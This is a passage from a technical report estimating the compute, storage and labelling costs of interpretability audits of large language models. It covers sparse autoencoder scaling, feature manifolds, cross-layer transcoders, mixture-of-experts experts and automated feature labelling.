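All of this assumes that a model has a definite number of features for a dictionary to find, which may not be true. A single feature for San Francisco in Anthropic's smallest dictionary became two more specific features in the middle one and eleven still more specific ones in the largest. Some of the extra features in a larger dictionary therefore divide concepts that a smaller one already had. Others cover new concepts, such as a group of earthquake features in the two larger dictionaries that had no apparent counterpart in the smallest. Templeton and colleagues say they would not know how to tell whether they had found all the features, and wonder whether that is the right way to frame the problem.

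Reconstruction error does not show how many features a larger model needs either. Gao and colleagues call comparisons of error between dictionaries of different sizes "arguably unprincipled", because a larger dictionary has more features to choose from and can reconstruct activations more easily whether or not its features mean anything. An infinitely large dictionary with one active feature per token could assign a separate feature to every possible activation, which would bring the error to zero without explaining anything.

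This problem seems to occur at realistic sizes. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that larger SAEs consistently reconstruct activations better, but that their performance on practical tasks often levels off or gets worse. However, Gao and colleagues tested whether their dictionaries contained features for 61 simple classification tasks, and larger dictionaries generally did better. More features probably help an audit up to some point, but we can't find that point from the error score.

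### Feature manifolds

Splitting could require a very large number of features if some concepts are continuous. For example, a model might represent the days of the week as points around a circle, which doesn't fit along a single direction. Such a multi-dimensional feature is called a feature manifold. An SAE can approximate the circle with a few features or cover it with dozens, each responsible for a shorter arc. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on a circle and found that the training loss kept falling slightly until the SAEs used dozens of features for it. Since training rewards any reduction in loss, an SAE might keep subdividing a common manifold and never learn a rarer concept.

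They worked out when this would happen. Suppose the *i*-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to *i* to the power −(1 + α), and that giving *m* dictionary entries to a manifold reduces the loss on it in proportion to *m* to the power −β. A large α means that frequencies drop quickly, and a small β means that a manifold goes on rewarding extra entries for a long time. The best allocation gives each entry to whichever feature reduces the total loss most. The number of distinct features found, *D*, then depends on the dictionary size *N*:

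$$D \propto N \ \ \text{if } \alpha < \beta, \qquad D \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)} \ \ \text{if } \beta < \alpha$$

When β is smaller than α, the most common manifolds take up a fixed share of the entries however large the dictionary becomes, and the ratio of distinct features to entries falls towards zero. Michaud and colleagues simulated a single manifold among ordinary features, and a dictionary with 100 million entries found only 3 million features. Nearly all of the compute for such a dictionary would go towards describing the manifold in unnecessary detail.

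It is not yet known whether real dictionaries behave this way. The researchers measured a β of about 0.05 on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, which is low enough to be worrying. But when they let the feature's strength vary, as it seems to in real models, the SAEs used about two entries per dimension and then stopped adding more. The researchers think this is probably the strongest argument that the problem does not occur in real models. If SAEs did subdivide manifolds, many entries should also point in nearly the same direction, but the researchers found few of these in the Gemma Scope dictionaries they examined.

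Their estimates of α are less reliable. One, 0.5 to 0.7, is based on how often Gemma Scope features are active. It is best set aside because it appears to treat the measured slope as α, while the formula makes the slope 1 + α. The other uses published scaling exponents for language models, which range from 0.07 to 0.34. By this report's own calculation, with α at 0.34 and β at 0.05, finding ten times as many concepts would take about 19 times as many dictionary entries, while with α at 0.07 it would take little more than ten times as many. Manifolds could therefore roughly double the dictionary size needed for each tenfold increase in concepts, or make almost no difference.

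### Error that larger dictionaries do not remove

Some of the remaining error may not consist of undiscovered features at all. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied what the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope dictionaries fail to explain. On layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active features per token, the unexplained share of the variation followed

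$$0.186 + 2.708\, W^{-0.317}$$

where *W* is the number of features. By this formula, going from 16,000 features to a million reduces the unexplained share from about 31 per cent to 22 per cent, and an infinitely large dictionary would still leave about 19 per cent.

Engels and colleagues then divided the error into a linear part, which they could predict from the original activations with a linear function, and a nonlinear part, which they could not. In the middle layers the nonlinear part hardly changed as dictionaries grew, and on layer 20 it stayed at about 12 per cent. New SAEs trained on the nonlinear part learned less interpretable features and reconstructed it less well than SAEs trained on the linear part, which suggests that it contains fewer unlearned features. It still reduced the model's accuracy in proportion to its own size. The tokens that larger dictionaries reconstructed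 poorly were also mostly the same ones as for smaller dictionaries.

Spending more on features and tokens will not get an auditor below the error floor, though a different method might. Engels and colleagues reduced the nonlinear error somewhat by using the outputs of dictionaries from earlier layers, but choosing active features more carefully on the same layer barely helped. The evidence comes from models with at most 9 billion parameters and dictionaries with at most a million features, so the floor in a frontier model could be higher or lower.

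The benefit of a larger dictionary also varies between layers of the same model. OpenAI fitted its formulas at a single layer of GPT-4. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single law could hold throughout a network by fitting separate curves for all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries. The shape of the activations predicted the differences between layers better than depth did.

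In experiments on 150 artificial datasets, Zaher and colleagues varied the shape of the activation data directly. The data's intrinsic dimension (the number of independent ways in which nearby activations differ) governed how quickly error fell as the dictionary grew, and its curvature governed how much error remained at the largest size. The results for real layers are less certain because most layers had dictionaries of only two sizes, which is too few to tell whether error was still falling slowly or had levelled off.

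Earlier studies found that intrinsic dimension tends to peak in the middle layers, where auditors often look for abstract concepts. A comprehensive audit would therefore need a different dictionary size for each layer, and a cost estimate based on one layer's dictionary size times the number of layers could be too high or too low.

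## Covering every layer: compute and storage

The simplest way to estimate the compute for a comprehensive audit is to set aside these differences, assume the same dictionary for every layer, and multiply the compute for one layer by the number of layers. The reference model has 80 layers, and the total can be anywhere from under 2 per cent to more than 100 per cent of its training compute, depending on the dictionary. All figures for the reference model below are original calculations.

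### One layer and eighty layers

Take a dictionary of one million features trained on 10 billion tokens. By the dictionary formula, one layer costs

$$12 \times 10^{6} \times 10{,}240 \times 10^{10} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}$$

One dictionary takes about 0.02 per cent of the 6e24 FLOP used to train the reference model. Eighty such dictionaries take 9.8e22 FLOP, or about 1.6 per cent.

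The second example is the GPT-4-sized dictionary discussed earlier, which has 16 million features and trains on 40 billion tokens. It takes 1.3 per cent of training compute for one layer and 105 per cent for all 80. This is 64 times as much compute as the first example takes, because the dictionary has 16 times as many features and trains on four times as many tokens. Developers usually choose powers of two for the number of features. With 1,048,576 features in the first example and 16,777,216 in the second, the totals for 80 layers are 1.7 and 110 per cent.

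Both examples assume one site per layer. Covering four sites per layer, as Gemma Scope 2 does, would take roughly four times as much compute and storage.

Recording activations from all 80 layers takes about as much compute as recording from one, because each token passes through every layer anyway. Running the reference model over 10 billion tokens takes 2e21 FLOP, or 0.03 per cent of its training compute, which is more than training the smaller dictionary on one layer takes. With recording included, going from one layer to all 80 raises the total for the smaller example about 31-fold, from 0.05 to 1.7 per cent of training compute.

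### Sparse kernels

The constant 12 in the dictionary formula comes from six matrix multiplications, each taking 2 FLOP for every pair of feature and activation dimension. Two run the encoder and decoder forward, and the other four compute corrections to the weights. Gao and colleagues wrote GPU routines, called sparse kernels, that skip the arithmetic for inactive features. The encoder's forward pass must stay dense because the SAE has to compute every feature's strength to determine which features are active, so the kernels can remove at most five of the six multiplications.

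| Dictionary on each layer | One layer | All 80 layers | All 80 layers with the full sixfold saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million features, 10 billion tokens | 0.02% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| 16 million features, 40 billion tokens | 1.3% | 105% | 17% |

The sixfold saving is a theoretical limit, and large dictionaries require other work that a FLOP count leaves out. Gao and colleagues had to split their 16-million-feature dictionary into 512 parts and exchange data between them at every step to find the most active features overall. The saving also depends on the type of SAE. Google DeepMind released only SAEs in which the number of active features varies from token to token, and its researchers did not find it worthwhile to extend sparse kernels to that type at the scale they were using. Even with the full saving, the larger example would take about a sixth of the model's training compute.

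### Features that span several layers

Eighty separate dictionaries could still duplicate some features and capture only part of others. A concept that appears in one layer may persist through many later ones, and each layer's dictionary then learns its own copy. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) gives this duplication as one reason why attribution graphs can grow to hundreds of nodes. A feature may also be spread across several layers (cross-layer superposition), so a dictionary trained on one layer would capture only part of it.

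In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained one SAE on the residual stream of every layer at once to look for shared features. They expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay active in later ones. Across 10 million tokens, individual features tended to be active at several layers, but on any single token a feature was often active at only one layer, which varied by token. Larger models had more overlap between layers. This suggests that duplication gets worse with size, but the largest model studied had only 3 billion parameters, so the evidence about frontier models is weak.

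A shared dictionary reduces the number of parameters but not the training compute. Lawson and colleagues found that training one takes about as much compute as training a separate SAE for each layer on the same tokens, because it still learns from one activation per layer for every token. On the reference model, a shared dictionary of 16 million features would have one-eightieth of the parameters of the full set of separate SAEs but would still take 105 per cent of training compute.

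### Cross-layer transcoders

Cross-layer transcoders deal with duplication more directly, by letting a feature read from one layer and write to that layer and all later ones. Each of those connections needs its own decoder. Features in the first layer of the reference model need 80 decoders, those in the second need 79, and so on down to one for the last layer. The total is

$$\frac{80 \times 81}{2} = 3{,}240$$

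compared with 80 for a separate transcoder on each layer. Each design also has 80 encoders, so the comparison is 3,320 blocks of weights against 160. For a model with *L* layers, the ratio is (*L* + 3)/4, which is about 21 for the reference model.

Without sparse kernels, compute rises by the same factor. A cross-layer transcoder with one million features per layer, trained on 10 billion tokens, would take 34 per cent of the reference model's training compute. With 16 million features per layer and 40 billion tokens, it would take nearly 22 times the training compute. A cross-layer transcoder's overhead grows roughly in proportion to the model's depth, whereas with one dictionary per layer, the number of layers cancels out of the overhead formula.

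Google DeepMind ran into this problem with Gemma Scope 2. Its researchers explain that a cross-layer transcoder's parameters and the compute needed by a naive implementation both grow with the square of the number of layers. They adapted OpenAI's sparse kernels so that compute grew roughly linearly instead. They used the kernels with BatchTopK, a training method that fixes the total number of active features in each batch. The kernels don't reduce the number of parameters, so the team split the decoder weights across many chips. It trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For all five model sizes, it also trained crosscoders, a related kind of dictionary, on four layers spaced through the model.

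Sparse kernels should help a cross-layer transcoder far more than an SAE, because nearly all of the transcoder's extra arithmetic is in the decoders. If only the encoders' forward pass stayed dense, the compute for the smaller example would fall from 34 per cent of training compute to about 0.3 per cent, hardly more than 80 separate dictionaries would need. Memory is likely to be a tighter limit than compute, because the transcoder would have 34 trillion parameters, 340 times as many as the reference model. At two bytes each, the weights alone would fill 850 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the optimiser would need still more memory for the running averages it keeps for every weight.

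The largest measured example is a cross-layer transcoder for Qwen3-8B, which Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained at ByteDance and described in *Cross-Layer TopK*. It has 32,768 features on each of 36 layers and, counting its blocks, about 94 billion parameters, more than 11 times as many as Qwen3-8B itself. On 128 GPUs, sparse decoding shortened a training step from 1.025 seconds to 0.355, a factor of 2.9. Based on FLOP alone, the speedup could have been nearly 60-fold. Much of the difference is probably time spent moving weights and data, which does not shrink in proportion to the arithmetic. At these step times, the full run of 3.2 billion tokens would take about 39 hours with sparse decoding and 111 without it.

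Even counted as dense arithmetic, that run took only about 0.1 per cent of the compute for pretraining Qwen3-8B on 36 trillion tokens (an original estimate). It took so little because the dictionary was small, and it left 27 per cent of the variation in the MLP outputs unexplained. Between 8,192 and 32,768 features per layer, each doubling reduced the unexplained share by about 11 per cent. If the trend continued, halving that share would take about 76 times as many features, and a run on the same number of tokens would take nearly 8 per cent of the pretraining compute, again counted as dense arithmetic. Zhuo and colleagues say that the quadratic growth of the decoder kept them from going larger.

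Anthropic's recipe for cross-layer transcoders can add to the compute required because reaching a chosen number of active features takes several training runs. The recipe uses JumpReLU, a method in which the researcher sets a penalty on active features and learns only after training how many remain active. When Zhuo and colleagues tried it with a target of 360 active features per token, they ended up with 452, and 41 per cent of all features were dead. Their own method fixes the total for each token, and the split among layers is learned during training. Most layers from the 10th to the 22nd received 12 to 14 active features each, while the last received fewer than one, partly because features from earlier layers already accounted for much of its output. The low count therefore does not show that little happens in the last layer.

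A university group can easily train cross-layer transcoders for small models. Draye and colleagues trained one with 65,536 features on each of the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B, using about 300 million tokens, in 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) reports that training on Gemma 2 2B with a single A100 took 34.4 hours for a cross-layer transcoder and 8.2 hours for an SAE. The gap was smaller on GPT-2 Large, where the transcoder took 6.2 hours and the SAE took 2.1. Dictionaries that fit on one GPU avoid the memory problem, so these training-time ratios are a poor guide to frontier models.

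### Starting from single-layer dictionaries

An auditor who has already trained a dictionary for each layer can use those dictionaries as a starting point for a multi-layer one. Google DeepMind did this for Gemma Scope 2 because multi-layer dictionaries still took much more compute to train, even after the other improvements. It had trained the single-layer SAEs so that the most useful features tended to come first, and it began by combining the first features from each SAE. The combined dictionary contained many near-copies of the same concept from different layers.

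To avoid the copies, they worked through the layers from earliest to latest. Each time they chose a feature, they excluded the features in later layers whose read directions were most similar to its write direction. Training then began with many features active per token and reduced the number over 50,000 steps. In one crosscoder, the decoder directions were still fairly close to their starting values at the end of training, which suggests that the single-layer features were already good approximations.

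The researchers say that this shortened training but don't say by how much. The single-layer dictionaries also have to be trained first. An auditor who wanted them anyway would need no extra compute for this, but one who wanted only the cross-layer transcoder would have to subtract the compute used to train them from the saving.

### Storing the activations

Storing the activations for one token at one site takes the model's width times the number of bytes per value. At two bytes per value, that is 20,480 bytes for the reference model. Ten billion tokens fill about 205 terabytes at one site and 16 petabytes at 80 sites, and 40 billion tokens fill 66 petabytes at 80 sites. A cross-layer transcoder needs both the input and the output of every MLP, which doubles these totals. Google DeepMind has stored data on this scale, about 110 petabytes for Gemma Scope 2, but few outside auditors could.

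The auditor also has to shuffle the data, because neighbouring activations come from the same text and an SAE that receives them in order can learn spurious patterns. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) describes how the company's engineers replaced the slow method they had used to shuffle 100 billion activations of one kilobyte each. In the new method, each job reads only its own share of the data, shuffles it and splits it into 100 files. The first files from all the jobs together hold the first hundredth of the final order, the second files hold the next hundredth, and so on. One pass turns a large shuffle into 100 shuffles, each a hundredth of the size, and the engineers repeat the process until each piece fits in memory.

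In Anthropic's example, where each job can hold 100 gigabytes, three passes can shuffle a petabyte and four can shuffle 100 petabytes. One site of the reference model, with 205 terabytes, would need three passes. A cross-layer transcoder needs each token's activations from all layers together, so its 33 petabytes would have to be shuffled as one dataset, which would take four passes. Each pass reads and writes the whole dataset, but the number of passes grows so slowly with dataset size that shuffling should not prevent a large audit.

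Some groups avoid the archive by generating activations as they train. Zhuo and colleagues kept a buffer of 163,840 tokens, drew random batches from it and refilled it by running the model on new text. At two bytes per value, the buffer took about 97 gigabytes, while an archive of the whole run would have taken 1.9 petabytes. To mix more texts, they kept at most 512 tokens from each sequence and discarded the rest, so they had to run the model on more text than they used.

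Generating activations during training suits a cross-layer transcoder, which trains on all layers at once, but is less convenient for separate dictionaries. All 80 dictionaries would have to be in memory together to share a single run of the reference model, and they would have 1.6 trillion parameters in total in the smaller example and 26 trillion in the larger. If the auditor instead trained them one at a time and ran the whole model again for each, those runs would use 2.7 per cent of training compute in the smaller example, more than training the dictionaries themselves.

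Compression also reduces storage. Draye and colleagues shrank the archive for their Llama run from about 20 terabytes to about 4 by rounding each value to eight bits and compressing the result. The rounding introduced an error of 12.5 per cent into the activations.

### Replaying a smaller archive

An auditor can also store fewer activations and replay them during training, as Koriagin and colleagues did in their experiments. For each dictionary size, the table gives the smallest archive that came within half a percentage point of the best explained variance after training on 1.28 billion tokens, using one layer of Llama-3.1 8B. Storing the activations for all 1.28 billion tokens would take 9.54 tebibytes. The two middle storage figures were calculated for this report.

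| Features | Distinct activations needed | Storage | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 20 million | 153 GiB | 64-fold |
| 32,000 | 40 million | 305 GiB | 32-fold |
| 64,000 | 80 million | 610 GiB | 16-fold |
| 128,000 | 160 million | 1.19 TiB | 8-fold |

Each dictionary needed roughly 1,200 distinct activations per feature. If that held at larger sizes, one million features would need about 1.2 billion distinct activations, and storage for all 80 layers of the reference model would drop from 16 petabytes to 2. Sixteen million features would need nearly 20 billion, about half of the 40 billion in the training run, so replay would only halve storage, to 32 petabytes. These projections go far beyond the dictionary sizes in the table and the models in the study, which had at most 8 billion parameters. Koriagin and colleagues worked on one layer at a time and did not repeat their main runs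 to see how much the results varied by chance.

Replay saves compute only on running the model. It would cut the total compute for one layer of the reference model by slightly more than half in the smaller example, but the total for all 80 layers by only about 2 per cent, because recording is a small part of that total. Replay therefore helps a comprehensive audit mainly by making it easier to store.

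Explained variance may also be the wrong test for an audit. In a set of shorter runs, automated interpretability scores needed two to four times as many distinct activations as explained variance did to get close to their best values, although the remaining differences were small. Rare concepts are a more serious concern. Koriagin and colleagues point out that replay cannot teach an SAE about a feature that never occurs in the archive. If a feature occurs with probability *p* on each token, and tokens are independent, the chance that an archive of *U* tokens misses it entirely is

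$$(1 - p)^U$$

An archive of 40 million tokens has about a 67 per cent chance of missing a feature that occurs once in 100 million tokens. With 1.28 billion distinct tokens, that chance falls to about 3 in a million. Such a feature is too rare to affect explained variance noticeably, so an archive could pass the test and still lack a dangerous concept that the auditor was looking for.

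## Mixture-of-experts models

The reference model is dense, but many of the largest open models are mixture-of-experts models. In these, most or all layers replace the single MLP with a set of smaller ones, called experts. One layer works like this:

1. The attention heads do the same work as in a dense model, and the token's activations then reach the router, a small matrix with one row for each expert.
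2. The router computes a score for every expert and selects the few with the highest scores.
3. It turns the selected scores into weights, which in many models add up to one.
4. Each selected expert processes the activations, and the others do nothing for this token.
5. The layer multiplies each expert's output by its weight and adds the results to the residual stream.

The router chooses experts separately for each token at every layer. Mistral Small 4, for example, has 128 experts and activates 4 per token. vLLM's guide to running the model, *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603*, also lists one shared expert, which processes every token.

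### Total and active parameters

Training compute depends only on the active parameters, but how much information a model stores may depend on the total, because different experts can store different information. The cost of an audit could therefore rise with the total number of parameters even if the cost of training stays the same.

Mistral (2026) lists 1.05 trillion parameters for Mistral Large 4, of which 52 billion are active, so the ratio of total to active parameters is about 20. Gerke, in *Large 4*, reported nearly the same ratio for the preview version, with about 49 billion active out of roughly 1 trillion. For Mistral Large 3, released less than a year earlier, Mistral (2025) lists 41 billion active out of 675 billion, a ratio of about 16.

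If the number of features grows in proportion to total parameters, Mistral Large 4 needs dictionaries about 20 times larger than those for a dense model with 52 billion parameters, although the two models cost about the same to train on the same text. If the number of features grows with the square root of total parameters, it needs dictionaries about 4.5 times larger.

A sparse version of the reference model illustrates the effect on overhead. It has 2 trillion parameters in total but the same width, depth, training data and 100 billion active parameters, so training it still takes 6e24 FLOP. The table's baseline is a dictionary of one million features, trained on 10 billion tokens, for each of the 80 layers. The percentages are original calculations of dictionary training compute as a share of the model's training compute.

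| Features grow with | Features per layer | Same number of tokens | Tokens grow as features to the power 0.65 | Tokens grow in proportion to features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 1 million | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Square root of total parameters | 4.5 million | 7% | 19% | 33% |
| Total parameters | 20 million | 33% | 230% | 660% |

OpenAI measured the exponent of 0.65 on GPT-4. The choice of row matters more than the choice of column, but no published study appears to have settled which row is right by comparing feature counts in dense and mixture-of-experts models of matched size. Under the theory that models learn separate units of knowledge, parameters serve as storage, which favours the bottom row. That row remains possible even though the residual stream has a fixed width, because width sets no useful limit on the number of features.

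The ratio also matters if the auditor compares the sparse model with a dense one of the same total size. A dense model with 2 trillion parameters would take 20 times as much compute to train on the same text. With identical dictionaries, its audit overhead would be one-twentieth of the sparse model's, because routing reduces the compute needed to train the model but not the compute needed for the dictionaries.

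### One dictionary per layer or one per expert

An auditor can ignore the experts by training dictionaries on the residual stream after each layer has added up the expert outputs. Each layer then has one site to analyze, however many experts it contains, and recording activations takes relatively little compute because running the model uses only the active parameters. Adding experts raises the cost of the audit only if the dictionary needs more features.

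Decomposing each expert separately multiplies the number of sites. With 256 experts in each of its 80 layers, the sparse reference model would have 20,480 sites. If the router sends each token to 8 of a layer's 256 experts and spreads tokens evenly, each expert processes one token in 32. The auditor then has to run 32 times as much text to give each expert's dictionary as many activations as a residual-stream dictionary would get.

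The table compares the options, again as shares of training compute and from original calculations.

| Approach | Text | Recording | Dictionary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dictionary per layer, 1 million features | 10 billion tokens | 0.03% | 1.6% |
| One per expert, 1 million features each | 320 billion tokens | 1.1% | 420% |
| One per expert, 1 million features shared out across the layer | 320 billion tokens | 1.1% | 1.6% |
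| One per expert, 1 million features shared out, no extra text | 10 billion tokens | 0.03% | 0.05% |

Giving every expert a full-sized dictionary takes 256 times as much dictionary compute as covering the residual stream. Dividing the million features among the experts, about 3,900 each, removes that increase. Without the extra text, this takes even less compute than covering the residual stream, because the router has already partly sorted the tokens and each token trains only the small dictionaries of its eight active experts. Some dictionary designs save compute in the same way.

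The saving disappears if experts share many concepts, because each small dictionary then has to learn its own copy of those concepts from far fewer examples. Storing 10 billion activations from every expert would also take about 4.2 exabytes, nearly 40 times the archive for Gemma Scope 2, so an auditor would have to generate the activations during training.

### Uneven routing and rare experts

Real routers can send vastly different volumes of tokens to experts in the same layer, as Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) note in *The Expert Strikes Back*. If an expert in the sparse reference model received a tenth of an even share, the auditor would need 3.2 trillion tokens of text to collect 10 billion activations from it, and just recording them would take about 11 per cent of training compute.

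For an expert that receives a hundredth of an even share of tokens, the auditor would need 32 trillion tokens, over three times as many as the model trained on. The expert would have seen only about 3 billion tokens during training. It may have learned less than the other experts, but an auditor can't assume that what it learned is harmless.

A dictionary shared by all the experts does not solve this problem, because it tends to miss rare features. The auditor could add text of the kind the expert handles, but only after finding out what kind that is. For example, Herbst and colleagues found that an expert in layer 44 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of Alibaba's open models, responds to the administrative geography of Iran, and gazetteers would supply plenty of text for it. The auditor could not choose text this way for a dangerous specialism that nobody suspects.

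### Dictionaries trained on mixture-of-experts models

The two mixture-of-experts models in the Qwen Team's suite are Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, each with about 3 billion active parameters. For its dense models, the team set the number of features at 16 times the width. According to *Qwen-Scope*, it added a second set for the two sparse models, at 64 times the width, to capture more fine-grained features.

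The wider set shows that the team thought extra features would be useful, but it does not measure how many features a sparse model needs. The wider dictionaries also allow 100 active features per token, compared with 50 in the narrower ones, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of width. The team's experiments on detecting toxic text and creating safety training data used dense models, so they do not help answer this question.

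In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance (2026) studied the experts in layers 4, 30 and 46 of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The model has 48 layers with 128 experts each, activates 8 experts per token, and has no shared expert. For each of the three layers, they trained an SAE with 1,048,576 features on the experts' combined output, before the layer adds it to the residual stream. Training used about 3.2 billion tokens per SAE.

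By the dictionary formula, each SAE took about 8.2e19 FLOP, or 0.013 per cent of the compute needed to pretrain a model with 3 billion active parameters on 36 trillion tokens. SAEs for all 48 layers would take about 0.6 per cent. For a dense model with 30 billion parameters trained on the same text, the same 48 SAEs would take only about 0.06 per cent of the pretraining compute. These figures are this report's own calculations.

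Training on the combined output lets the auditor trace features back to experts without a separate dictionary for each one. If expert *j* has weight *g* and output *u*, the input to feature *i*, before the SAE decides which features are active, is

$$w_i^{\text{enc}} \cdot \sum_j g_j u_j + b_i^{\text{enc}} = \sum_j g_j \left(w_i^{\text{enc}} \cdot u_j\right) + b_i^{\text{enc}}$$

Each term in the sum on the right is the contribution of one expert, and the split is exact. With 8 active experts and 100 active features per token, computing the split takes less than a thousandth of the arithmetic needed to run the model (this report's own estimate).

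Zhuo and colleagues averaged each expert's share of the positive contributions to a feature over 1.5 billion tokens. They counted an expert as dominant if its share was at least 20 per cent. An even split among all 128 experts would give each 0.8 per cent. Depending on the layer, 57 to 62 per cent of features had exactly one dominant expert, and 85 to 93 per cent had one or two. The router's weights do not fully explain this concentration. At layer 30, the largest weight averaged 23 per cent, but the largest contribution to a feature averaged 51 per cent.

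Every expert dominated some features, which is mildly reassuring about rare experts, although one expert in layer 46 dominated only 83. The text came from the training data of another model, Olmo 3, because Alibaba has not disclosed Qwen3's data mixture. An expert that looks minor on this text could matter more on other text.

Even with a million features, the SAEs left 12.6 per cent of the variation unexplained at layer 4, 25.1 per cent at layer 30 and 7.6 per cent at layer 46. A thorough audit would therefore need a better SAE for layer 30. The researchers did not train matching SAEs on a dense model, so these results cannot show whether routing makes a layer harder to decompose.

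### Reading whole experts

An auditor might be able to skip the dictionaries if the experts were easy to interpret. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts, while dictionaries with a million features per layer would contain about 50 million features in total. Labelling every expert would need only forward passes and a few thousand descriptions.

Herbst and colleagues argue for this approach. They first tested how well individual neurons represent concepts, using 12 models and 58 concepts from grammar, LaTeX, code and ordinary text. For each concept, they trained simple classifiers on between 1 and 64 neurons from one expert, or from the MLP in one layer of a dense model. If a classifier works with a single neuron, that suggests the neuron is dedicated to the concept. Single neurons in experts often came close to the best score, while those in dense models did much worse.

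Their best control compares OLMoE-1B-7B, which has 7 billion parameters but only 1 billion active, with the related dense model OLMo-7B. The sparse model clearly outperformed the dense one, so the advantage is not simply due to having more total parameters. Models that activated a smaller share of their experts also did better. However, the method picks the best layer for a dense model and the best expert in any layer for a sparse one, which gives many more chances to find a good classifier in a sparse model. The researchers also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already done part of the classification.

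A sparse model could be easier to interpret neuron by neuron and still take longer to interpret completely. If each neuron stood for one concept, the number of concepts to interpret would grow with the number of neurons, and so roughly with total parameters.

Herbst and colleagues labelled whole experts in selected layers of three models. They gave a language model the 20 passages on which an expert contributed most to the residual stream, and the words the expert promoted in those passages, and asked for a one-sentence description of the expert. A second language model used the description to distinguish passages where the expert was active from passages where other experts were active. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on the F1 measure, where 1 is perfect.

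The researchers then wrote new prompts to check the descriptions of 30 experts in OLMoE. For example, according to its description, one expert responds to "the" in "the elephant in the room" and promotes "room". In most cases the expert was the largest contributor to the expected word or among the top eight. But OLMoE activates eight experts per token, so any active expert with a positive contribution is in the top eight. The comparison with other prompts is more convincing, since the router did not select the expert in 80 per cent of those cases.

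The ByteDance results support part of this. At layer 30, GPT-5.5 classified 86.7 per cent of the features sampled from one expert as related to Java development, compared with 1.9 per cent of features from the other experts. For an expert on arithmetic and polynomials, the share matching its label was 59.1 per cent, so even a sensible label can leave out many of an expert's features. Other experts combine unrelated subjects, such as coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness, or *Star Wars* and competitive programming in Python.

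The median expert dominated about 7,400 to 8,000 features, depending on the layer. That number partly reflects the size of the dictionary, since a million features divided among 128 experts is about 8,000 each, so it is not a count of the concepts an expert represents. Still, a nine-word label cannot describe thousands of features well enough to rule out a dangerous one. Herbst and colleagues do not claim that each expert has a single meaning. They recommend treating the labels as tentative summaries and checking them, for instance by switching experts off.

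Whole-expert labels also leave out the attention heads, and they are likely to be less informative for shared experts, which process every token. Herbst and colleagues lacked the memory and compute to test the largest current models, such as DeepSeek-V3, but they expect their findings to hold there because those models have similarly sparse routing.

Expert labels could still make a targeted audit cheaper by showing where to look first. At layer 30, one expert is labelled "biomedical genetics and disease terminology" and another "refusal constructions and safety request framing". An auditor interested in biological weapons or in how the model refuses requests could start with the features those experts dominate. The auditor would also have to search other features, because 13.6 per cent of the features in that layer had no dominant expert, and a general disposition such as deception may not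 belong to any one expert.

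## Labelling the features

A comprehensive audit of the reference model needs about 84 million labels if each of the 80 layers has one million features, and about 1.3 billion if each has 16 million. (These totals take one million as 2^20 and 16 million as 2^24.) A language model can write each label for a fraction of a cent. Whether the total cost is significant depends on how much text the labelling model must process for each feature and how large that model must be.

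### Writing and testing a label

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, that uses compute in three steps. The researchers first recorded where each feature was active over 10 million tokens of text. They then gave Llama 3.1 70B forty 32-token excerpts for each feature, with the active tokens marked, and had it write a short description. Finally, they gave a language model the description and new excerpts, and asked it to pick out the ones that activated the feature.

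Ten million tokens provide too few examples of rare features. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, 15 per cent never fired on the sample. Larger dictionaries have rarer features, so they need more text. Running a billion tokens through the reference model and the encoders of all 80 dictionaries would take about 0.03 per cent of training compute with one million features per layer, and about 0.5 per cent with 16 million (original calculations). An auditor could avoid most of this extra compute by saving examples near the end of dictionary training, when the encoders are running anyway.

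Testing a label usually takes more compute than writing it. The forty excerpts come to 1,280 tokens, so with instructions a label probably takes two or three thousand tokens to write. EleutherAI's simplest test, detection, takes about 17,000 tokens for 100 excerpts. Much of that is instructions repeated with every batch of five excerpts, so a provider that caches repeated text would process only about 5,100 new tokens. Fuzzing is similar, but tests whether marked tokens in each excerpt fit the label. Simulation, the older method, involves predicting how active the feature is on every token and takes far more compute.

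The table gives prices from three studies. The figures for Llama 70B are EleutherAI's 2024 estimates. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) reports the cost of writing labels with two OpenAI models. The newest price is from *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), in which Chen used Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of generating text.

| Task | Model | Input tokens per feature | Dollars per 100,000 features |
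|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Llama 3.1 70B | – | 20 |
| Writing | GPT-4o-mini | – | 17 to 21 |
| Writing | GPT-4o | – | 282 to 353 |
| Detection | Llama 70B | 17,000 | 588 |
| Fuzzing | Llama 70B | 19,600 | 676 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | Llama 70B | 104,900 | 3,600 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | Llama 70B | 496,900 | 18,700 |
| Detection | Jev | 13,800 (est.) | 58 |

EleutherAI's price for writing labels looks too low. Its testing prices imply a rate of about 35 cents per million tokens. At that rate, 20 dollars would buy fewer than 600 tokens for each of 100,000 features, which is less than half the length of the forty excerpts. The tenfold drop in the price of detection comes almost entirely from Jev's lower price per token. Jev's developer has not disclosed its architecture, so outsiders cannot tell whether the compute fell by as much as the price.

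### Why precision is expensive to test

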